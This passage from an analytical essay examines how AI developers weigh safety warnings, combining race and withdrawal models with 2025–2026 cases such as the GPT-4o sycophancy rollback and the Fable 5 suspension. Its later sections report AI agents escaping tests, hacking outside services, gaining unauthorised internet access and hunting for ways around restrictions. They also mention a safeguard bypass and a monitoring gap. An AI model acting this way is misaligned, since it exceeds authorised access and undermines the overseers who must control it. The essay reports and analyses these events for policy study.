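The percentages are low because a joint stop is worth so much more than a race in this example. More surprisingly, faster news can make things worse. A firm that has agreed to stop on a certain date can instead keep racing until it hears that its rival has stopped. When news travels quickly, the firm loses little by waiting for it, and avoids being the only one to stop.

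Suppose there is an 8.3% chance that the rival is willing to stop. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to reach its rival, the firms can stop on an agreed date. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, waiting for confirmation is too tempting, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.56 units, the news travels fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile. Firms that barely trust each other might therefore end up worse off if they improve their monitoring only partway.

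### When waiting brings knowledge

In both papers, a firm that slows down is waiting for something outside its control, either the safety threshold or its rival. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper about races between states, a state also has reason to wait because the longer it studies a technology, the more safely it can use it.

Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up in each period. A state can wait, or deploy the most capable version that its knowledge allows. At level 2, it can also choose a less capable version that it understands better. At level 3, it can win without risk. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is the states' enmity, as in *Racing to the precipice*. Both states get −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity is below 1, so both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

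If two states are tied at level 2 and both wait for full knowledge, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of −e/2, where e is enmity. If one deploys the cautious version, the race may end at once, in either victory or disaster. Deploying beats waiting when the chance of disaster is less than e/2 times the chance that deploying ends the race. If deploying has a 50% chance of ending the race, the state deploys when the risk of disaster is below 7.5% at an enmity of 0.3, or below 15% at an enmity of 0.6. A warning that raised the estimated risk from 5% to 10% would therefore give a state a reason to wait at the lower enmity, but it would still deploy at the higher one.

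In another example, Stafford and colleagues examine the least risky equilibrium when one state is ahead and enmity is again 0.3. If the most capable versions carry less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both states use them, whether ahead, behind or tied. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader chooses the cautious version, though both will use the most capable one if the laggard catches up. Above 20%, neither uses it at level 1 or 2. A safety improvement that cut this risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy versions they had been avoiding, and the overall chance of disaster would rise. When a developer responds to a warning by adding safeguards, a partial fix can be worse than none if it leads the developer or its rivals to release a system they would otherwise have held back. A large enough improvement still reduces the danger.

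In the model, a laggard is more dangerous than an equal if enmity is high and its technology has a good chance of working. It then deploys a version it barely understands, and would be more careful if it caught up. If either the enmity or the chance of success is low, the laggard waits, and the danger is greater once the two are level. AI companies presumably mind losing to each other less than hostile states do, so most of them would fit the second case. A company that expects to go out of business if it falls further behind may be an exception.

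### An experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished, and the main analysis used 338. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

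The winner could lose everything it had earned in the race if it had made unsafe choices. The chance of this loss was a stated maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. One player's unsafe choices could never trigger this loss for the other.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time, with a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of −0.03.

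The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their model had predicted. That group chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The differences from the other two groups were small to moderate, with effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.32, and only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. (One figure caption reports the difference the wrong way round, but the tables agree on its direction.)

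The payoffs help explain why the higher risk had so little effect, since raising it does little to change the incentive to stay slightly ahead. In a nine-round race, if both players always choose safe development, they tie and get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice instead, that player wins outright and expects about 99 points, even when the maximum risk is 90%. Against a rival who always chooses unsafe development, a player earns only 5.4 points by always playing safe, compared with 6.8 by matching the rival.

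The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their registered predictions had failed. In the strongest of these findings, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe, after controlling for the player's own last move and position in the race. This resembles the threat that sustains pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where each firm stays slow only while the other does, although the players retaliated far less consistently than those firms would.

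The size of this effect depends on the method. Some pairs may have been more reckless than others to begin with, which would make partners' choices look alike even if neither was responding to the other. When the researchers used a model that gave each pair its own baseline, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds that a player who had chosen safely would then make an unsafe move by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also warn that these associations do not show that one player's move caused the next.

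The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Among players who had chosen safe development in the previous round, and whose rivals had too, each step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant, and was no longer so when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. Among players whose own last choice had been unsafe, those further ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose unsafe development again. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness, but weaker evidence that falling behind makes them reckless in the first place.

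## Withdrawing a system already in use

Withdrawing a system cuts off revenue the developer already earns and disrupts people who rely on the product, whereas holding back a finished system costs the developer revenue it has yet to earn. Anthropic switched off its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after launch. By then it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a British member of Parliament who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using it. These users could switch to a rival, and The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark* called OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the best option left.

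Withdrawal can also look like an admission of fault. A company can often hold a system back without the public hearing about it, but customers notice when a product disappears, and anyone who says the product harmed them may cite the withdrawal as proof that the company knew it was dangerous.

Withdrawal, like restriction, works only while the developer controls access. Once the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone may have kept a copy. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic model of release decisions, therefore counts a one-time, irreversible loss against open-weight releases.

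### One withdrawal as evidence for the next

Suppose two developers have similar systems on the market, and there is a 10% chance that both systems share a serious flaw. Keeping a system in use earns its developer 2. If the flaw is real, a developer whose system is still in use faces a liability of 10, which covers lawsuits, fines and lost trust. Unlike a shared catastrophe, this is a loss that it can escape by withdrawing, whatever its rival does. If p is the probability of the flaw, staying is worth

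2 − 10p

and withdrawing, for now, is worth 0. At 10% danger, staying is worth 1. A developer should withdraw once the danger exceeds 20%.

Now one developer runs the test from the earlier examples and gets a flag, which raises its estimate of the danger to 31%. Staying is then worth −1.1, so the developer withdraws. Its rival has run no test but can work out why the first developer left, so its estimate also rises to 31% and it withdraws too.

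This is an informational cascade of withdrawals rather than releases. If the rival ran its own test and found no sign of danger, its estimate of the danger would return to 10% and the cascade would stop. As with releases, a third developer should give no weight to a second withdrawal that merely followed the first.

In the same example, a developer that releases a system at 10% danger and cannot withdraw it has an expected payoff of 1. If it can test the system after release and withdraw it when the test raises a flag, the expected payoff rises to 1.28, because it avoids an average loss of 1.1 in the 26% of cases that are flagged. The ability to withdraw is therefore worth 0.28. A developer that publishes its weights gives this up, because it cannot recall them.

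### Why nobody wants to leave first

So far, a developer that withdraws has lost only its earnings from this system. But some customers who move to a rival will never come back. If the first developer to withdraw loses a further 1.5 in this way, withdrawing after the flag is worth −1.5 and staying is worth −1.1, so it stays. The rival sees nothing unusual, still puts the danger at 10%, and stays too. The cascade never starts, and only one company knows about the flag.

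The more a developer would lose by leaving first, the stronger the warning it needs:

| Extra loss from leaving first | Danger at which a developer leaves | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.25 |
| 1 | 30% | 3.9 |
| 1.5 | 35% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 50% | 9 |

A cascade can also stop after one withdrawal because customers move to the rival. If the extra business raises the rival's earnings from 2 to 3.5, staying is worth 0.4 even at a 31% chance of danger. But more users may bring more claims. If the liability grows in proportion, to 17.5, staying is worth −1.9 and the rival also withdraws.

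In other cases both developers want to leave, but each would rather the other went first. Economists call this a war of attrition. Suppose both have seen the same flag, so that each loses 1.1 for every year it stays. The first to leave also loses 0.5 in customers, while the second loses nothing by leaving. Each developer then loses about 0.021 by waiting a week, but saves 0.5 if its rival leaves during that week. The expected saving equals the loss from waiting when each developer has about a 4% chance of leaving in any week, and on average it takes 12 weeks for one of them to leave. If the first to leave lost 1 instead, the average would be 24 weeks. There are also equilibria in which one developer leaves at once because it is sure that the other never will.

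Waiting can also bring information. *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game* (Murto and Välimäki, 2011) studies players who learn about their prospects from private experience and from seeing who leaves. Their prospects are related, so one exit is bad news for everyone else. Players gain no customers when another player leaves, but they still stay longer than their own evidence alone would justify, because they may learn something from the others. Players accumulate bad news privately, and exits then come in waves at unpredictable times, even when there are many players.

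The running example can produce such a wave. Suppose three developers each have a private flag from an independent test, and each would lose 1.5 by withdrawing first. Someone who saw all three flags would put the danger at 88%, but each developer sees only its own and puts it at 31%, so none withdraws. Then one gets a second flag, raises its estimate to 64% and withdraws. The other two can infer that it had more than one flag. Adding their own, they each reach 88% and withdraw too. To an outsider, they would seem to have panicked over a single withdrawal, although each already had evidence of its own.

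If no company has withdrawn a system, that is weak evidence that the systems are safe. The first withdrawal may come well after the companies between them knew enough to justify it.

### Toys and painkillers

Customers are less likely to move to rivals if they think the rivals' products have the same flaw. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012) examined toy sales in the United States after a large number of recalls in 2007, many of them over lead paint. Sales of the affected types of toy fell that Christmas, and companies that made similar toys but had recalled nothing also lost sales.

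A company that has built its software around a language model seems more likely than those parents to go to a competitor after a withdrawal, because it usually needs another language model, while the parents could buy a different kind of present. If AI customers did react like the parents, a developer that withdrew a system would lose less ground to its rivals and have less reason to wait for one of them to withdraw first.

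A group of painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors shows how sellers respond to a warning about a similar product. The drugs work in a similar way, so a danger in one was a reason to suspect the others. Merck withdrew rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in September 2004, after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it than among those taking a placebo. Pfizer kept selling its own two COX-2 inhibitors, valdecoxib and celecoxib. It continued to sell celecoxib even after a trial reported that December linked high doses to heart problems. Pfizer withdrew valdecoxib in April 2005, when the US Food and Drug Administration asked it to, partly because of rare but serious skin reactions. Celecoxib stayed on sale with a stronger warning.

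Merck's withdrawal made people look harder at the two similar drugs still on sale, but it did not immediately end their sale. The second drug left the market six months later, after more evidence emerged and a regulator stepped in. The third stayed on sale because regulators weighed its risks separately. Pfizer had a commercial reason to keep selling, since patients who had taken Merck's drug needed another painkiller. It also had a medical argument, because drugs that work in similar ways can still differ in how dangerous they are.

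### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, which raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

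Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back based on the testers' impressions alone. It chose to launch, and later called this "the wrong call".

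The users' approval was much weaker evidence than it looked, because people tend to like flattery. If a flattering model wins this kind of trial 80% of the time and a balanced one wins 60% of the time, a win makes it only slightly more likely that the model is flattering. Training may have had the same weakness, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this helped weaken the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The testers' vague unease was more informative because it came from a different kind of observation.

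OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, feedback and internal monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI made this decision itself, and its accounts mention no government order and no pressure from competitors in either direction. It attributes the launch to the favourable user tests and the reversal to what happened afterwards. Rivals had little reason to withdraw anything, since OpenAI traced the fault to its own combination of training changes. A company using similar ratings might still have wanted to check its model.

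OpenAI also had unusually little to lose from the rollback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they kept a working product throughout. In terms of the example above, the extra loss from leaving first would be close to zero. The case shows that a developer can reverse a release within days when it has a good earlier version to restore. It is much weaker evidence of what the same company would do if a withdrawal sent its customers elsewhere.

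### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had much more to lose in June 2026, and its withdrawal was not voluntary. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had extra safeguards to block dangerous requests.

The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers had found a way of prompting Fable that got past the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, relaying Politico, cites a source who says the administration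 had asked Amazon for feedback.

The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or remove the model. Dario Amodei argued in a series of calls that the bypass was narrow. The company had a 90-minute deadline, according to a person familiar with it. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

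The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had refused to act. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei had declined to fix the fault or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking gave a similar account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), while a source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic had not withdrawn Fable before the order arrived, and it publicly objected to recalling a model over a narrow bypass. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases.

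#### How strong the evidence was

Amazon's technique got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit.

If that is right, attackers could have got the same help elsewhere, so Amazon's result was poor evidence that Fable gave them anything new. It was better evidence that the safeguards could fail, which mattered because Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous to give the public, so the case for releasing Fable depended on its safeguards. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. Anthropic replied that it had found no method that disabled the safeguards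 broadly, and that it had warned at launch that no model was likely to resist every bypass.

Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a stake in the answer. The company says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, agreed that both Anthropic's old and new safeguards were extremely strong. The government gave no details of its concern in the order, so outsiders could not compare the two cases. Officials may also have had other reasons to act. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the government suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this with the company.

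#### What rivals did

The shutdown did not lead to a cascade of other withdrawals. GPT-5.5 stayed available, as did Anthropic's older models, although Anthropic had named GPT-5.5 as capable of the same work. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the capability level of Mythos. Competitors also learn less from an ordered withdrawal than from a voluntary one. Anthropic insisted that its model was safe, so rivals could infer something about the government's fears from the shutdown, but not that Anthropic's own tests had found a serious flaw.

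OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said nothing publicly about the dispute in its first week. Later in June, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Altman said the process was not "optimal". Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its planned June launch, but Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) does not link the delay to any warning.

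Leaving similar models available may also have limited what the suspension achieved. Commey finds that restricting a model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage if they can find substitutes faster than defenders can. If Anthropic's tests were right, attackers had substitutes from the first day for what Amazon had found. But they would have had none for Fable's stronger abilities if someone had found a way to unlock those too.

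#### Who decided, and what it cost

The government decided when Fable went offline and when it could return. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned on 1 July, after about 18 days offline. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with officials on procedures for future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

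Competition gave Anthropic a reason to resist withdrawing Fable. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes it as racing OpenAI to list its shares. But a company that believed Anthropic's assessment of the evidence would have kept Fable on sale even without a rival, so the episode does not show that competition made Anthropic ignore a warning it believed. The dispute shows that a developer and a government can interpret the same result so differently that only one of them sees a reason to withdraw the system.

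Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained about restricted coding and censored answers to basic biology questions.

The number of customers Anthropic lost because of the suspension is harder to determine. After Fable returned, the company repeatedly extended subscribers' access to it at no extra charge, which The Decoder's *Anthropic extends free Fable 5 access for subscribers* (2026) attributes to price competition from GPT-5.6 Sol. Spending data from 70,000 American companies, reported by the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal in *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*, later showed Fable stuck at 11% of business spending on Anthropic's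 tools while OpenAI was gaining. The article mainly blames Fable's price. OpenAI's cheaper model reached the wider market within weeks of Fable's return, so these figures cannot show how many customers left because of the shutdown and how many would have left anyway.

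## What developers did after warnings in 2025 and 2026

Developers act on warnings more often before release than after, when customers may already depend on the system. The table lists the main public cases from 2025 and 2026. The last entry is a precaution that no particular warning prompted.

| Date | Developer and warning | How far confirmed | Response | Length | Rival releases around then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
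| May 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 might help novices make weapons of mass destruction | Not ruled out | Release with stricter safeguards | No known delay | Updated Gemini 2.5 models |
| July 2025 | OpenAI: "high-risk areas" of an open-weight model | No finding announced | Hold for more tests | About 3½ weeks | Kimi K2 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent might help novices make biological weapons | No definitive evidence | Release with stricter safeguards | No known delay | Grok 4 |
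| July–August 2026 | OpenAI: agents escaped a test and hacked outside services | Confirmed | Partial training pause | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Muse Glimmer, Grok 4.6 |
| July–August 2026 | Anthropic: Claude entered outside organisations' systems during tests | Confirmed | Pause of some evaluations and training environments | Several weeks | Muse Glimmer, Grok 4.6 |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI: Astra might have Critical hacking ability | Confirmed by 1 September | Restricted release | 27 days from warning to first release | Claude Fable 5.1 |
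| By 15 September 2026 | Meta: safety and security concerns about a Muse model | Unclear | Delayed launch | Unclear | Unclear |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI: a research model gained limited internet access | Confirmed | Pause in training its most capable models | 11 days | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its instructions | Found in OpenAI's own tests | Hold, then replacement | 50 days until GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 models |
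| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic: misuse filters too weak for more capable models | Anthropic's own finding | Hold on new frontier releases | Still in force on 30 November | GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: no specific incident | Not applicable | Later start to training the next model | At least six weeks | GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon |

### Releasing with restrictions

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with protections meant for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said it had not established that the model needed these protections, but could no longer rule out the need as it had for earlier models. The protections included filters for a narrow range of weapons-related questions and tighter security against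 theft of the model.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm but applied the safeguards for that level of danger.

Both companies acted as though the warning were true without waiting to find out. This can be easier than running a long second round of tests if the safeguards are ready and inconvenience few ordinary customers. It also avoids the hardest decision in the earlier examples, which was how much delay a better answer is worth.

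OpenAI took the same approach to the hacking abilities of Astra and its successor. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), an article from a small Russian-language technology site, says that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for hacking. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. None of its earlier public models had received that rating. OpenAI expanded its monitoring, tightened its filters and released both models to paying subscribers.

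Models in which developers can only deploy or hold cannot represent these decisions. Adding a third option to the earlier example of two developers whose flagged systems are 69% likely to be safe shows what difference it makes. Suppose each developer can also release its system with restrictions that reduce its prize by 10% and prevent most of the damage. As before, the prize is 4, each developer loses 10 if an unrestricted release leads to catastrophe, and release costs 1.

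| Damage that restrictions prevent | Restrict while rival holds | Hold while rival restricts | Both restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.34 | −0.15 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.88 | −0.62 | −0.37 |

If restrictions prevent 95% of the damage, both developers release restricted systems, and each gets slightly more than the 0 it would get by holding back. Neither wants to remove its restrictions, because it would expect to lose 1.31 even if doing so won it the whole market.

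Restrictions that prevent only 80% of the damage create a new prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by releasing a restricted system, whether its rival holds back or releases a restricted system too, but if both do so, each loses 0.37. Without the option of restricting, both could have held back. Partial safety improvements had the same effect in Stafford and colleagues' model.

Restrictions also don't remove the worst outcome. If the rival releases without restrictions, the developer is exposed to the full catastrophe whatever it does. It then does best by dropping its own restrictions, which gets it −2.69, compared with −2.83 for keeping them and −3.08 for holding back.

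A restricted release can therefore show restraint, or it can be a way to sell something the company would otherwise not have released. Which it is depends on how much damage the restrictions prevent, and the companies do most of the measuring themselves.

### When the model does not stay within its limits

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a model that overstepped its instructions. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

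During their attack on Hugging Face that month, OpenAI's agents also hacked four other services, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research settings where they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning of its latest models intended for release, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

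OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause in training lasted two weeks, but the new monitoring is ongoing, and the company estimates that it uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. A competitor that doesn't monitor its models could put that much computing power into research, so the safeguards may be a greater competitive disadvantage in the long run than the pause.

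The next pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown weaknesses. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training restarted on 1 October, after 11 days.

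The tests gave OpenAI information it could act on, which is what makes waiting valuable in the earlier examples. It is harder to tell whether 11 days was long enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a separate review in which METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, found a weakness that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

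GPT-6.1 Astra had a related problem. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up too easily. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that this version was less prone to "laziness" than its predecessors. Its persistence made it more useful to customers but could also lead it to do things they had not authorised. In such cases, the size of the prize and the probability of danger can rise together, although they are separate in the running example.

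Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the published information did not show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might leave the underlying fault in place. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, on 17 November.

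Anthropic disclosed a similar problem that July, saying Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

In these cases, developers imposed restrictions after warnings about what a model could do for a malicious user, but turned to pauses or holds after warnings that a model might exceed its instructions. One explanation is that developers can filter requests for help with a weapon, but filtering requests does little to stop a model from overstepping while it carries out a harmless one.

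The strength of the evidence may explain it just as well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already done damage, while nobody had shown that Claude Opus 4 could help anyone build a weapon. A developer also bears more of the loss when its model hacks another company during training, because it is directly exposed to legal claims and embarrassment. There are too few cases to choose between these explanations.

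### Waiting for a safeguard

In July 2025, Sam Altman delayed the release of OpenAI's open-weight model for a second time to allow more safety tests, although the company had not announced any dangerous result. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Silicon UK reported the delay in the context of strong competition in open models, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had started that January. The delay therefore had a commercial cost. Safety may not have been the only reason for it, since OpenAI also said it wanted the model to be good "along every axis".

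OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the company's researchers had trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it, and that even this version fell short of OpenAI's High threshold. The extra time revealed no danger at that level, as one would expect for most systems in the running example.

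In autumn 2026, Anthropic held back new models because, according to Dario Amodei, its filters for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for more capable ones. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models". Anthropic had also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

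Anthropic separately delayed its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks, moving the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and said it would wait longer if it had not made enough progress by January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the delay did not affect any model already on sale. Smaller research projects also continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

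How damaging the delay was depends on which competitors matter. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, a much wider gap than the few months between the leading American companies. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead but less than a quarter of a six-month lead. The smaller projects may also have recovered some of the lost time.

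Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this sets it back in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

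### Reports of shortened testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, where earlier testers had had months. The article cited eight people familiar with the process and linked the change to pressure to keep up with competitors. Some testers had less than a week with o3. GPT-4 had a six-month testing period, and a person who had tested it said that some of its dangerous abilities came to light only after two months.

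OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it was confident in its methods. Automation can save time without making a test worse. But METR, which tested o3 before its release, also said it had worked in a relatively short time and with only simple tools. This supports the claim that outside testers had little time, although it doesn't show that OpenAI missed a danger as a result.

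Google faced a different complaint, that it published safety documentation too late. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reports Google's explanation that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. This is evidence of late reporting, which is a lesser fault than late testing, but the delay meant that outsiders could not check Google's claim when the model was released.

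Shorter testing can reduce the number of warnings a developer receives. In the running example, a clean result from the full test lowers the probability of danger to about 3%. If a rushed test catches only 40% of dangerous systems instead of 80%, and flags as many safe ones as before, a clean result leaves the probability at about 8%. The rushed test also flags only 220 of every 1,000 systems instead of 260. A developer that used it could appear more responsible because it would have fewer warnings to ignore, even though it knew less about its systems.

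### Whether rivals slowed down too

Soon after the Hugging Face attack, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described AI developers as facing a prisoner's dilemma. Altman had just said that developers might need to pace AI progress so that society had time to protect itself. Meanwhile, other companies kept releasing models. Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer on 10 August (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, 2026), and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 two days later (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, 2026).

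The same thing happened in September. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's pause began (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). It announced Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, the day the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra became public, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days later. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan and therefore weak source, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

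The timing of Sonnet 5.5's launch is poor evidence that rivals took advantage of OpenAI's restraint. A company takes longer than a day to prepare a launch, so Anthropic is very unlikely to have planned this one in response to that day's news. Google also limited initial access to Argon, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

Launches are also so frequent that some would coincide with any long hold. If five rivals each released a notable model every 60 days on average, independently of one another's releases and pauses, there would be about a 60% chance of at least one release during an 11-day pause and a 98% chance during a 50-day hold. A launch that a rival brought forward or postponed would be evidence of a response.

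Cases where developers seem to match each other's restraint are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, but each had discovered that its own models had got into other organisations' systems, so they may have been reacting separately to similar warnings. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, mentioned his company's delay of a Muse model while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta did not present its delay as a response to anyone else's restraint.

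OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day, before Amodei announced Anthropic's hold on 30 November. A company can't deliberately match or exploit restraint it doesn't know about. OpenAI had restarted training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October, so for three weeks a rival relying on its public statements would have believed it was still paused. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of lag makes pacing harder to sustain.

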